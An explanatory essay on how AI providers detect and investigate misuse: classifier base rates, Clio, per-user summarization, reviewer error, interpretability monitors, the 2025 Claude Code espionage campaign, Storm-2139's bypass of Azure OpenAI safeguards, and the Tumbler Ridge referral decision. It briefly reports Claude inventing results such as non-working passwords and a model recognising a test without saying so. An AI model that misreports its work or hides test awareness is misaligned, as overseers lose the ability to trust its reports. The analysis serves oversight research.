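Stronger privacy would also make jailbreaks harder to investigate. In the invented chemistry case, the analyst found six accounts by searching for similar prompts. If each had belonged to a different EFS customer, no analyst at Anthropic could have run that search. Anthropic could perhaps have its scanning software look for the pattern and count the matches, but neither company's announcement mentions this. Even then, the chemist couldn't read the answers to judge how dangerous they were.

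### When someone steals a customer's credentials

Suppose someone steals a bank's access key and uses it to develop hacking tools. No single request is alarming enough for the classifiers to block, but over three days the pattern becomes clear.

Under Anthropic's standard rule, a flag would let an approved reviewer read the conversations. The reviewer could see what the user was building but probably couldn't tell whether the user was a thief, a dishonest employee or one of the bank's own security testers. Under EFS or PSP, the alert would go to the bank, whose security team could check which system normally uses the key and whether any approved tests were under way. If the team found no innocent explanation, it could revoke the key within minutes.

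This is the case that EFS suits best, and it seems to be common. Anthropic lists the theft of business customers' credentials among the misuse it has seen in recent months. But the customer has to respond to the alerts. Help Net Security describes the alert queue as "now yours to staff". A large bank has people watching alerts day and night, but a small company might not open a Friday evening alert until Monday. Anthropic also gets an alert under EFS, so it could phone the customer or suspend the key if nobody responds.

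The customer also needs good records of its own, because an alert can contain very little. According to OpenAI's documentation for its safety alerts, which doesn't mention PSP, an alert gives a broad category such as "potentially_unintended_data_transfer", the model, a request ID and whether OpenAI registered a block. The field for the reason is empty for ZDR requests. A customer that couldn't match the request ID with its own logs wouldn't know what had happened.

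If the thief has access to the bank's cloud account as well as the stolen key, he may be able to delete the stored conversations or the Safety Cases. The bank could reduce this risk by keeping the logs in a separate account that its ordinary administrators can't change. Under the standard rule, the thief would also have to break into Anthropic or its cloud partner.

A thief using keys stolen from three companies is harder to catch because each company holds only a third of the evidence, and the software may find too little in any one account to raise an alert. Anthropic originally argued that it needed to retain conversations to compare activity "across time and accounts". EFS can do this for a single customer's accounts. Anthropic hasn't explained whether the software can also compare different customers' conversations, which would be difficult if each customer's data has to stay in its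 own cloud.

### When the customer is the wrongdoer

If the customer is a front company for a criminal group, the software detects the attack and sends the full alert to the criminals. They learn that the provider has noticed them and roughly which conversations triggered the alert. They also control the stored evidence.

The provider's real-time classifiers still block clearly harmful requests, and the provider can suspend the account based on its own alert. But the alert gives only a category and a severity level, which are weak evidence. A security firm that tests its clients' networks with their permission could trigger the same alert as a criminal group. If the provider suspends everyone with a severe alert, it will cut off legitimate businesses. If it asks for an explanation instead, the criminals can choose to share only the conversations that make them look innocent.

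OpenAI's Safety Retention procedure partly addresses this. If OpenAI reasonably needs to investigate or prevent "severe risk activity", it can make a model ineligible for ZDR for a particular customer. OpenAI may then keep any content its classifiers flag as a possible violation and let its staff read it. This gives investigators evidence, but OpenAI must first notify the customer in writing. A criminal who owns the company would read the notice and stop, although a careless insider at a legitimate company might never hear about it. The procedure also can't recover conversations from before the change.

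For the older evidence, the provider could keep only a hash of each conversation while the customer kept the text. In a dispute, the customer would have to produce text that matched the hashes, so it couldn't edit a conversation undetected or deny that one had existed. It could still refuse to hand anything over, but the provider could close the account if it did. Neither company's announcement mentions such a scheme.

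For now, the main protection is choosing customers carefully. Both companies restrict these arrangements to eligible customers, and a criminal group would find it much harder to pass as one, such as a bank, than to sign up for an ordinary account. Anthropic also limits its temporary ZDR mainly to customers' internal applications, so that most users are the customer's own employees. A business that sells a chatbot to the public has far less control over who uses it. Some products built on Claude may still offer ZDR to their own eligible business customers, under terms agreed with Anthropic.

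Careful selection makes wrongdoers rare, but a front company that passed the checks could do serious harm. Closing its account would stop it from using that model, but it might already have broken into several organisations. A reviewer who could read the conversations might find the victims' names and warn them, whereas a provider with only a category and a severity level wouldn't know whom to warn.

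## Finding the few cases that need a human reviewer

Large AI services handle millions of messages a day, nearly all of them harmless, so automated systems select the conversations that authorised reviewers can open. Even an accurate system will select mostly harmless conversations, because harmful ones are so rare.

### Why most flags are false

Suppose a company handles 100 million conversations in a day and 100 of them are seriously harmful. Its safety classifier catches 90% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. It would then flag 90 harmful conversations and about 100,000 others, so reviewers would have to open more than 1,100 flagged conversations, on average, to find each harmful one.

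In general, the share of flags that are correct is

$$\frac{bs}{bs+(1-b)f},$$

where $b$ is the share of conversations that are harmful (the base rate), $s$ is the share of harmful conversations the classifier catches, and $f$ is the share of harmless ones it wrongly flags. Here $b$ is one in a million. A classifier that caught every harmful conversation would add only ten true flags. For half of the flags to be correct, the classifier would have to wrongly flag fewer than one harmless conversation in a million.

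The company can instead add a second check, such as a slower and more capable model that reads only what the classifier flagged. Suppose this check keeps 90% of the true flags and 1% of the false ones, and a person needs ten minutes to review each conversation.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Time to review them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| All conversations | 100 | 99,999,900 | 16.7 million hours |
| Flagged by the classifier | 90 | about 100,000 | about 16,700 hours |
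| Kept by the second check | 81 | about 1,000 | about 180 hours |

The second check reduces the number of reviewers the company needs from more than 2,000 to 23, assuming eight-hour days. About one in 13 of the conversations those 23 people open is harmful, but 19 of the 100 harmful conversations never reach a reviewer.

This calculation assumes that the two checks err independently, so the second check wrongly keeps 1% of harmless conversations whether or not the classifier flagged them. In practice, both will probably flag some of the same harmless conversations, such as a student's question about network security. If the second check keeps 20% of the harmless conversations that the classifier flagged, reviewers get about 20,000 of them and need more than 3,300 hours to review them.

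Shared errors can help because the second check then discards fewer of the harmful conversations that the classifier caught. If it misses only the ten that the classifier already missed, it keeps all 90 of the others. But running the second check on all traffic wouldn't find those ten either.

### Clio: grouping similar conversations

Both checks in this example judge conversations one at a time, so they miss abuse that shows up only across many conversations. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe a system that Anthropic built to find such patterns without having staff read the raw text. It works in five steps:

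1. A model answers set questions about each conversation, such as what the user wanted, and leaves out private details. Ordinary code records simpler features, such as the number of messages.
2. The system turns each short answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and groups conversations whose numbers are close together.
3. A larger model reads a sample of the answers in each group and writes a title and summary for the group, again without private details.
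4. The system drops groups with too few accounts or conversations, and another model removes any group whose summary still contains private information.
5. The system sorts the groups into broader categories, which analysts explore on a map or as a tree.

For safety investigations, Anthropic skipped the fourth step and let a small number of authorised staff trace results back to accounts. It needed to identify accounts to ban them, but this meant the strongest privacy protections didn't apply to the people under suspicion.

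Anthropic tested Clio on 19,476 artificial chats in 15 languages. Anthropic had generated the chats, so it knew the topic of each one. Clio put 94% of them in the correct category out of 20 broad ones, compared with 5% for random guessing. On a similar set of chats about harmful subjects, it got 84% right. Tamkin and colleagues think Claude's reluctance to discuss those subjects explains part of the drop and may also have made the test chats worse.

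Staff also compared 200 real conversations with their summaries and judged 96% of the summaries accurate. The most common error was leaving out some requests from long conversations about several topics.

An automated auditor looked for private information at each stage of an analysis of 5,000 conversations. It found some in about 10% of the raw conversations, 1.5% of the individual summaries and none of the group summaries. But privacy layers can share weaknesses. Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) showed in *CLIOPATRA*, using a local copy of Clio, that all the layers can fail together.

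Clio found abuse that checking conversations one at a time would have missed. In one case, many accounts were asking Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but reviewers examined the accounts, concluded that they were working together to produce spam, and removed them. Anthropic did not automatically ban accounts based on Clio's groups.

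The method is also cheap. Tamkin and colleagues estimated that analysing 100,000 conversations cost about $49 at 2024 prices. At that rate, the 100 million conversations in the example would cost about $49,000 a day.

Clio is much less useful for rare harms because it finds only patterns that many conversations share. If the 100 harmful conversations in the example came from 100 people with different aims, Clio would probably find none of them.

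Anthropic still uses the system, which it renamed Anthropic Insights in August 2026. The 2024 accuracy figures describe older models, so they are a poor guide to how well the system works now. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a trial in which three outside research groups used the system to study conversations from April and May. When the results reveal misuse, Anthropic passes the grouped data to its Safeguards team.

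Researchers write the questions that the model answers about each conversation, and the trial also showed that a badly worded question can put conversations in misleading categories. The outside groups first tested their questions on a public set of chats, but some questions that worked there failed on real Claude traffic. Anthropic acknowledges that these errors are hard to catch because nobody can read the underlying conversations.

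### Hierarchical summarization: examining one user in depth

Anthropic uses a different method to examine individual users. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, by Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, described it in February 2025, a few months after Anthropic released a feature that lets Claude operate a computer. A user who asks Claude to click a button on a website could be running an ordinary software test or a click farm, which cheats advertisers with fake clicks.

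A model first summarizes each interaction in a few hundred tokens (short pieces of text), including what the user wanted and any effects in the real world. The original can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens and include images. The model then reads hundreds of these summaries together, usually from a single user, and writes a report on the overall pattern. The report includes possible harms, a harm level and representative interactions. Anthropic uses the harm level to decide which reports people should review.

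The reviewer reads the report first. If it seems to show a violation, the reviewer opens the cited interactions and a random sample of others. The citations let the reviewer check the evidence quickly, and the random sample helps show whether the model misrepresented the user by picking out a few unusual requests.

Safeguards staff compared summaries of single interactions with the originals, using both real traffic and Anthropic's own attack tests. They judged 96% of the summaries accurate enough, and 98% complete enough, to decide whether the interaction was harmful. A reviewer could still miss something serious if a user made one dangerous request among several hundred harmless ones. The summary of that interaction could leave out the dangerous part, or the report on the user could leave out the whole interaction.

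The reports are harder to test because they contain more inference. Sumers and colleagues compared the harm levels with reviewers' judgements and found the reports highly reliable, but they give no figures. Reviewers would also probably have missed any report that wrongly cleared someone, because they read the interactions only if they agreed that the report indicated a possible violation.

The method can find harms that nobody listed in advance, because the model is instructed to flag anything clearly harmful. For example, it flagged attempts to buy ingredients and parts for explosives, which its list of harms didn't explicitly cover. A classifier trained only on the listed harms might well have missed them.

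### What a person adds

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025) describes several investigations that combined both methods with classifiers. In one, a user was developing software to collect leaked passwords for security cameras. Some of the work was ordinary programming, such as making code easier to maintain, but the user's wider activity showed that the aim was to get into other people's cameras. Anthropic banned the account.

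A model can summarise a customer's activity, but a reviewer can also use information from outside the conversations, such as that the customer runs authorised security tests or that an earlier warning was a mistake. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio can't tell for certain what a user intends. Reviewers can't always tell either, but they can ask the customer for an explanation or wait for more evidence before deciding on a ban.

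Human reviewers may also recognise a new kind of abuse. The most novel case in Anthropic's report was a commercial service that ran more than 100 fake social media accounts for political clients in several countries. It used Claude to write posts and to decide when each account should like, share or comment on other people's posts. The accounts mostly promoted moderate views, so many individual requests probably looked unremarkable. An investigator who knows how influence campaigns work can see why one operator would need so many political personas.

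Once a reviewer confirms a new pattern, the company can search for other accounts that fit it and train a classifier to detect it. A few such discoveries lead to much larger investigations, as with the espionage campaign that Anthropic uncovered later in 2025.

### Where reviewers go wrong

Reviewers face a milder version of the classifier's problem, since most of the conversations they open are still harmless. Suppose they miss 10% of the harmful conversations that reach them and wrongly confirm 2% of the harmless ones as harmful. Of the 1,081 conversations in the example, they would confirm about 93, of which 20 would be harmless. If the company banned the account behind every confirmed conversation, more than a fifth of the bans would be mistakes.

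A second reviewer could check all 93 in under 16 hours, far less than the original 180. This would catch most of the mistakes if the second reviewer didn't know the first reviewer's decisions and didn't tend to make the same errors.

Some mistakes come from fatigue. At ten minutes each, a reviewer would get through 48 conversations in an eight-hour day without breaks, and only three or four would be harmful. Experiments on visual search, such as looking for weapons in X-ray images of luggage, have found that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Conversation reviewers probably do too. A company could measure the effect of fatigue by slipping in test cases with known answers and comparing error rates early and late in a shift.

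Reviewers may also defer to the model. In the procedure Sumers and colleagues describe, the reviewer reads the model's report before seeing any evidence. Someone who has just read that a user is probably running a click farm may interpret an ambiguous request as evidence of one. To find out how often this happens, a company could give the same cases to reviewers who haven't seen the report and compare their decisions. It could also hide the harm level until the reviewer has recorded a judgement.

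Disagreement between reviewers is harder to interpret. Reviewers who often disagree may be careless, or the company's rules may be unclear, for instance about violent fiction. How much people disagree also matters when judging a model's ratings. Tamkin and colleagues report a correlation of 0.84 between Claude's and people's ratings of how harmful 200 conversations were, where 1 would mean identical rankings, but they don't report the correlation between two people's ratings. If that was also about 0.84, Claude agreed with people roughly as well as another person would, but if it was 0.95, Claude did noticeably worse.

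Tamkin and colleagues give repetitive work and distressing material as reasons to limit human review, although they don't measure the effect of either. Better filtering gives reviewers less to read, but a larger share of it is distressing. If reviewers in the example worked straight from the classifier's flags, each would see a harmful conversation about once every 23 working days. After the second check, each would see three or four a day. A company that improves its filters may therefore need to give reviewers shorter shifts or more varied work.

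### Estimating what the system misses

A team that reads flagged conversations learns how many flags are false, but nothing about the harmful conversations that went unflagged. In the example, the classifier misses ten conversations out of nearly 100 million. The team could review every flag perfectly and still not know whether the classifier had missed ten harmful conversations or ten thousand.

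Reading a random sample of the unflagged conversations works only for common failures. The team would have to read about 10 million conversations to find one of the missing ten. If it read 1,000 and found nothing harmful, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 0.3%, or about 300,000 conversations a day. Sumers and colleagues add that having people read unflagged traffic raises privacy concerns.

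Anthropic has used a model to do the first reading. Tamkin and colleagues took a random sample of 500,000 conversations, and Claude rated how concerning each one was from one to five. They used Clio to group the conversations and compared the average rating in each group with how often the existing classifiers had flagged conversations in that group.

Claude's ratings and the classifiers' flags mostly agreed, with a correlation of 0.71. But the classifiers had flagged only 31% of conversations in one group of unrestricted role-play on sensitive themes, which Claude rated as concerning. They had also wrongly flagged groups of harmless conversations, including job applications, programming questions related to security and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters. Tamkin and colleagues treated Claude's ratings as correct, so the comparison could not reveal harm that both Claude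 and the classifiers missed.

A team can estimate what share of harmful conversations a classifier misses by comparing it with a second detection method. If the second method finds 50 harmful conversations and the classifier had flagged 45 of them, the classifier appears to catch about 90% of harmful conversations. This estimate requires the two methods to err independently. If both find only the easy cases, the classifier may have flagged all 50, and the team will wrongly conclude that it misses almost nothing.

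Reviewers' time is more useful on conversations that the second check rejected, where misses are more likely than in traffic that the classifier didn't flag. In the example, the second check rejects nine harmful conversations and about 99,000 harmless ones, so about one in 11,000 rejects is harmful. That is about 900 times the rate in the unflagged traffic. The team could start with the rejects that the second check came closest to keeping.

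A company can't rely on finding the rarest failures in its logs, so it has to create test cases. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* says that some serious misbehaviour by models may be too rare to appear in routine traffic, so OpenAI has AI agents vary tasks and settings to try to provoke it. OpenAI can then check whether its safeguards would have detected the failure. A company can test its detection of misuse by users in the same way, by having staff pose as malicious users and counting how many of these test cases reach a reviewer.

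### Reading a model's internal activity

When an agent may have misbehaved, reviewers have usually relied on its actions and written reasoning, but these are becoming less informative. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. A reviewer could read the whole transcript and still not know why the agent acted as it did.

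Anthropic is developing tools that translate a model's internal activity into text. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes one such tool, the natural language autoencoder, which consists of two language models. The first turns a snapshot of the internal activity, a long list of numbers, into a written description. The second tries to reconstruct the numbers from the description alone, and training rewards the pair for an accurate reconstruction. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, the tool helped reveal cases in which the model had recognised a test without mentioning it.

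Anthropic announced in December 2026 that some of its production monitors now use tools of this general kind, but Lindsey cautions that they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary defence. One reason for caution is that the autoencoder's training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being true or easy to understand. A reviewer who reads that an agent intended to hide something still needs to look for supporting evidence in the transcript, or rerun the task with the suspected cause removed.

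## The 2025 espionage campaign run through Claude Code

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected suspicious activity in Claude Code, a tool that lets its model, Claude, write and run software. A hacking group was using Claude to break into organisations. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), published on 13 November, describes attacks on roughly 30 targets, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and says a handful succeeded. Anthropic attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group and believes it was the first large cyberattack carried out mostly by AI.

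### Judging a whole course of conduct

The operators falsely claimed to work for legitimate security firms that were testing defences, and each task they gave Claude looked like ordinary work for such a firm. Real testers make very similar requests, so a reviewer who read only one conversation could also have believed them.

Anthropic detected the attack because it went on for so long. The company hasn't disclosed which of its systems flagged it or how long the group had been active by then.

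The investigators then studied the activity as a whole and found that at its peak the group sent thousands of requests, often several per second, much faster than people can work. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the work and that humans stepped in for perhaps four to six important decisions in each attack.

The choice of targets is better evidence of a crime than speed, since honest testers also automate their work. A security firm has permission from each organisation it tests, and one operator is unlikely to have permission from 30 companies and government agencies in several countries at once. An investigator can also ask a target whether it hired a tester. The group also had Claude sort stolen data by its intelligence value, which a defensive test doesn't require.

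The transcripts were not fully reliable as evidence because Claude often overstated its results and sometimes invented them, for example by reporting passwords that didn't work. An investigator who believed every reported success would have counted too many victims. Anthropic says it validated the successful break-ins, but it doesn't explain how.

### Ten days of bans and warnings

The investigation took about ten days. Anthropic's Threat Intelligence team, which investigates serious misuse, used Claude to help analyse the enormous amount of data. The team banned accounts as it found them, notified affected organisations "as appropriate" and worked with the authorities. Anthropic published its report about seven weeks later.

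The company hasn't disclosed how many accounts it banned, when it banned the first one or which authorities it told. It is also unclear whether all of the roughly 30 targets got a warning or only those the group had broken into. An organisation that kept the attackers out would still want to know it had been targeted, because the group might try again.

### How investigators link accounts

Anthropic's 2025 report doesn't explain how the team connected the accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026, gives some examples of how this can work. In one influence operation, about 70 seemingly independent news websites shared the same hosting and had domains registered from France within ten weeks. Investigators traced them to a single Claude account and a French advertising agency. In other influence operations, people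 reused instruction files almost word for word across hundreds of sessions.

Linking accounts matters most when a group spreads its work across many of them. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) reports Anthropic's allegation that the Chinese AI company Moonshot sent almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 fraudulent accounts in ten days. That averages fewer than six requests per account per day, so no account would have stood out by its volume.

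A weak link between accounts can implicate innocent people. Suppose a service has 10 million accounts, and one in 1,000 connects through the same private network service as the attackers. That clue matches 10,000 accounts, nearly all of them innocent. If one account in 1,000 also shares a second, unrelated feature with the attackers, only about ten accounts will match both by chance. But clues are often related. People in the same country may favour the same network service and write in the same language, so many more than ten innocent accounts could match both.

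### Naming a state

Even a perfect set of links shows only that the same people ran the accounts. Investigators need other evidence to establish who employed them.

Anthropic attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group with "high confidence", a phrase intelligence analysts use for judgements that rest on strong evidence but aren't certain. It described the group as well-resourced and professionally coordinated, and found signs that the group had passed its access to other teams for longer operations. These details suggest organised espionage rather than ordinary crime, but they don't point to any particular country, and Anthropic published no evidence for naming China.

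The company may have had good evidence that it couldn't publish, such as registration details or information from a government. Publishing it could have shown the group what to hide next time. But outsiders have to take the attribution on trust. China's Foreign Ministry replied that the country does not support hacking, according to *Security researchers question whether coding agents allow unprecedented automated attacks*. The denial is weak evidence against the attribution, since the ministry would probably have denied a true accusation too.

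In 2026 Anthropic explained more of its reasoning. It connected one Russian-speaking operator to Midnight Blizzard, a known Russian espionage group, because the operator's targets and methods matched the group's and public reporting supported the link. It traced another espionage operation to Chinese speakers who probably lived in Changsha, and identified two of them as undergraduates. One had interned at a Chinese security company. Anthropic did not say that the Chinese government had directed them. It was similarly careful about the French advertising agency, whose clients it couldn't confirm.

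Anthropic also warned in a 2026 report that an operation's sophistication no longer reliably indicates who is behind it, because AI lets individuals do what once took a skilled team. The report calls the 2025 campaign "suspected state-sponsored", which sounds less certain than the earlier "high confidence", although Anthropic may not have intended a change.

### Whether to ban at once or keep watching

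When investigators find an attacker's account, they can ban it immediately or leave it open for a while to discover the attacker's other accounts and targets. Anthropic banned accounts as it found them and kept searching for the rest.

An immediate ban stops attackers from using the account against more people, but it also alerts them that they have been detected. They can open new accounts, switch to another company's model or run a downloadable model on their own computers. The company that banned them may then be unable to track them or warn their next victims.

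Suppose a group has ten accounts, investigators have found four, and each account breaks into one organisation every two days. If the investigators watch for two days, find the other six accounts and ban all ten together, the group breaks into ten organisations before the ban. If they ban the four at once and still find the others in two days, there are six break-ins. But if the ban makes the group more careful and the search takes six days, there are 18. In this example, watching first leads to fewer break-ins only if an early ban would make the search take longer than three and a third days.

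Investigators can't know that in advance, and the harm from waiting is more certain than the benefit. Of the ten break-ins during those two days, four come from accounts the company already knew about and could have closed. Those victims would have good reason to be angry. Attacks also move quickly now. In one 2026 case, criminals went from first access to bulk data theft within hours. In another, attackers went from one stolen credential to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours.

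An AI company also has less reason than most security teams to leave an attacker's account open and watch it. If it has retained the conversations, it can search them for earlier victims after banning the account. Watching only adds information about what the attackers do next, which is useful mainly for finding accounts that nobody has linked yet. If the company does leave an account open, it can reduce the harm by warning targets immediately. I expect a long watch to be justified only rarely, when the known accounts are doing little damage and are likely to lead the company to more damaging ones.

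A ban may also come too late to help. If the 2025 group had passed its access to other teams, those teams could have stayed inside a victim's network after Anthropic closed every account. Only the victim could remove them, so the warning mattered more than the ban for organisations already compromised. In a 2026 case from Mali, a consultant used Claude to build a surveillance system that monitored about 25 million SIM cards. The Next Web notes that the finished system ran on local models, so banning the account didn't affect it.

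### The missing indicators

Many security researchers complained that the 2025 report gave them almost nothing to check. Anthropic published no indicators of compromise, the traces that investigators of a break-in usually release, such as the addresses of the attackers' servers or identifying features of their tools. The University of Melbourne's *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* explains that other organisations can look for these traces to find out whether they were victims too.

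Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher quoted by CyberScoop, criticised this omission and said the techniques were all "off-the-shelf". A consultant quoted in The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* rated the report "90% Flex 10% Value".

Anthropic agrees that the group relied mostly on common open-source tools. This may partly explain the lack of indicators, since traces of tools that thousands of honest testers also use would cause many false alarms. The addresses of the group's servers could still have helped defenders, and Anthropic could have withheld any that would have exposed a victim or disrupted a police investigation.

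Some sceptics also doubted that AI agents could carry out several steps of an attack without human help. That doubt is now harder to defend, because by September 2026 Anthropic had found criminals, spies and a lone political activist running attacks with AI agents. Those cases don't show who was behind the 2025 campaign or how many victims it had, so the complaint about evidence has held up better.

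SC Media pointed out that confirmation could take time because victims have to finish their own investigations and governments have to coordinate before accusing another state. The lack of outside confirmation in the first few weeks was therefore weak evidence against Anthropic's account.

Anthropic edited its public summary the day after publication to add a link and correct an error. It had first written that the attackers made thousands of requests per second, and changed this to thousands of requests, often several per second. Outsiders can't check either figure without the logs.

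### What Anthropic published in 2026

Anthropic has come closest to answering the complaint in the report it released on 10 September 2026. For several hacking cases, the report lists indicators such as server addresses, domains the attackers controlled and the IDs of their messaging groups. It lists none for the Changsha group, the case most like the 2025 campaign.

Outsiders can also compare parts of the new report with other people's work, which gives them better evidence than Anthropic's word alone. Microsoft had described one of the Russian-speaking operator's methods in July. An investigative group called All Eyes on Wagner gave Anthropic the tip that exposed a Russian influence operation in the Central African Republic, and independently confirmed who was involved.

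Published indicators can go out of date. The report covers activity as far back as December 2025, and attackers can change servers in much less than nine months. The Russian-speaking operator used AI to rebuild malware after security products recognised it, so a list of known files could become outdated very quickly. Old indicators are more useful for searching past records. A company that kept its network logs from the spring could discover a break-in in September, even if the attackers had left long before.

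### When the account holder is a victim

The September report also shows that an investigator could make a serious mistake by treating an account's owner as the attacker. Criminals whom Anthropic suspects of belonging to ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment, took AI access keys from organisations they had broken into. They used one of those keys for roughly three weeks to attack other organisations, compromising a French retail chain and probing an identity platform. Every request they sent to Claude appeared to come from the key's legitimate owner.

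That owner was also a victim, since the criminals used its key to disguise themselves and to get computing power at someone else's expense. If Anthropic had banned the whole account, it could also have cut off a product the owner's customers relied on. It would usually be better to revoke only the stolen key and warn the owner.

When someone uses a stolen key, the account's usual traffic often changes, but thieves can hide the change. In another 2026 case, a French-speaking activist ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys and mixed the requests with the owners' normal traffic. In such cases, investigators need the owners' records to tell the requests apart.

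The stolen key kept working for three weeks, which is a long time. Anthropic hasn't disclosed who noticed the theft or why it took so long, so it is hard to tell whether better monitoring by Anthropic or by the key's owner would have ended its use sooner.

### Storm-2139: a lawsuit as an investigation

Microsoft handled a similar problem very differently. In late July 2024, it discovered that someone was using customers' keys to make prohibited images with its Azure OpenAI Service. According to Microsoft's proposed *Amended Complaint* (2025), thieves had taken the keys from several customers, including companies in Pennsylvania and New Jersey. The group, which Microsoft calls Storm-2139, bypassed the service's safeguards and sold access to others. Users made thousands of harmful images, including nonconsensual sexual images of celebrities.

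When Microsoft confirms abuse, it normally emails the customer, who usually gets a chance to explain or fix the problem before Microsoft suspends the account. That chance is an important protection for customers whose keys have been stolen, and the email might be their first sign of the theft.

When Microsoft discovered the abuse, it cut off the group's access and strengthened its safeguards. Almost five months later, it sued ten unidentified people in federal court in Virginia. Law360's *Microsoft Corporation v. Does 4-10 Operating an Azure Abuse Network* (2024) dates the lawsuit to 19 December 2024. Suing unidentified people lets a company use the court's powers to gather evidence about them before it knows their names.

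The court let Microsoft seize a website that was central to the operation. Masada writes in *Taking legal action to protect the public from abusive AI-generated content* that the seizure would help Microsoft find out who ran the service and how it made money. The seizure also made it harder for the group to sell access through another stolen key, whereas banning a key stops only one source of access.

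The lawsuit also led suspected members to volunteer evidence. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) reports that they began emailing its lawyers to blame one another after the court papers became public on 10 January 2025. The emails are useful leads but weak proof, since the writers had an obvious reason to accuse someone else. Other people posted the lawyers' personal details and photographs online, a risk that a quiet ban would probably have avoided.

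On 27 February 2025 Microsoft named four defendants, who appeared to live in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It had also identified two people in the United States but withheld their names to avoid interfering with possible criminal investigations. Microsoft separated people who built or supplied the tools from those who used them. It alleged that three of the users gained unlawful access but did not appear to have made prohibited images.

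Courts can help where a company's own measures fall short. According to internetcases, a federal judge in New York noted in May 2026 that Microsoft had revoked more than 200 security certificates in another case without stopping the defendants, which supported the need for a court-ordered seizure. Such seizures can also disrupt government hackers. Microsoft's *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008* lists a 2024 court order that let the company seize 66 domains from a Russian state-affiliated group. But lawsuits are slow, and they work best when attackers depend on websites or services that a court can reach. Anthropic had to act against the 2025 campaign within days, and a state could ignore an American judgment.

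Microsoft reports that its action against Storm-2139 cut off the group's income and limited the group's ability to misuse AI. In February 2025, Microsoft was preparing to refer members to police in the United States and other countries. Its later account of the case mentions no arrests or judgments, although the same page reports arrests linked to one other cybercrime operation and prison sentences in another.

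## The Tumbler Ridge account and the decision to call the police

In June 2025 OpenAI banned a ChatGPT user who had described scenes of gun violence. Staff discussed telling the police, but the company decided not to. On 10 February 2026 the same user, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar, killed her mother, her half-brother, five pupils and an educational assistant in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, then killed herself. OpenAI's system had detected the account, so the dispute is about how the company responded.

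### The decision in June 2025

Soon after the shooting, The Wall Street Journal reported that Van Rootselaar had described violent scenarios to ChatGPT over several days. About a dozen OpenAI employees discussed alerting Canadian police, but management decided against it. The Decoder summarizes the Journal's report in *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*.

Ann O’Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, confirmed the outline in a letter of 26 February to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon. She wrote that an automated system had detected the account and sent it to human review. The reviewers found that the user had broken OpenAI's rules, but they did not find the "credible and imminent planning" required to refer her to the police. CityNews' *Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT account banned in 2025 for references to violence* (2026) quotes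 the test for referral as "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others".

### What the conversations could show

The magazine Mother Jones has published the most detailed description of the chats. According to CityNews' *‘Horrifying’: Focus on Tumbler Ridge shooter’s AI chats* (2026), the magazine reported that OpenAI closed the account because the shooter had asked for advice about mass-killing scenarios with a "famous real-world mall as the target". Mother Jones doesn't disclose its sources, but a federal judge has since noted that media coverage had already made many of the chats public, which suggests that the excerpts are genuine.

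A reviewer would have had to consider innocent explanations, such as that the user was writing violent fiction or trying to shock the chatbot. TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI faces lawsuit after Tumbler Ridge shooter uses ChatGPT for tactical advice* cites Fazl Barez, an AI safety researcher at Oxford, who argues that only patterns across several sessions can reveal a credible threat. OpenAI had several days of conversations, which are better evidence than a single prompt but still little help in determining whether the user owned a gun.

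Other organisations had information that OpenAI lacked. The table draws on CityNews' February report and The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s ban of Canada school shooter’s account raises scrutiny*. Some of the online material may date from after the ban.

| Where the information was | What it showed |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | Several days of gun-violence scenarios, reportedly including a real mall |
| Police | A history of mental health problems; officers had once removed guns from the home, but the household later got them back |
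| Roblox, a gaming platform | A game she had made about shooting people in a mall, with seven visits |
| Other websites | Posts about psychotic breaks and an interest in mass shooters |

These facts are much more alarming together than separately. OpenAI couldn't look up whether police had ever removed guns from her home, and the police couldn't see her chats. A referral would have let the police consider the chats alongside their own records, even if OpenAI's reviewers were unsure what the chats meant.

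### What "credible" and "imminent" required

A threat is credible if the person seems to mean it and could carry it out, and imminent if that could happen soon. According to O'Leary's letter, OpenAI later relaxed its criteria because a user might not discuss "the target, means, and timing" of an attack. The earlier criteria presumably relied heavily on all three. Public reports about the first account mention a possible target and a type of weapon, but no date.

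The attack came about eight months after the ban, at a school rather than a mall, so the reviewers were probably right that no attack was imminent in June 2025. But under the test, they had no reason to refer someone who might become dangerous later.

Waiting for signs that violence is imminent makes sense if someone can keep watching. A doctor who sees no immediate danger can schedule another appointment for the following week. But OpenAI closed the account, which ended the conversations that might have shown the danger growing. A company that bans someone over possible plans for violence should decide whether to call the police as if it will never learn anything more about that person.

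### Who had the authority to refer

The people suing OpenAI claim that two of its employees who reviewed the account saw a credible threat and recommended contacting the Canadian authorities, according to Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas por el tiroteo* (2026). This is compatible with the Journal's figure of a dozen, since more people may have joined the discussion after the first review.

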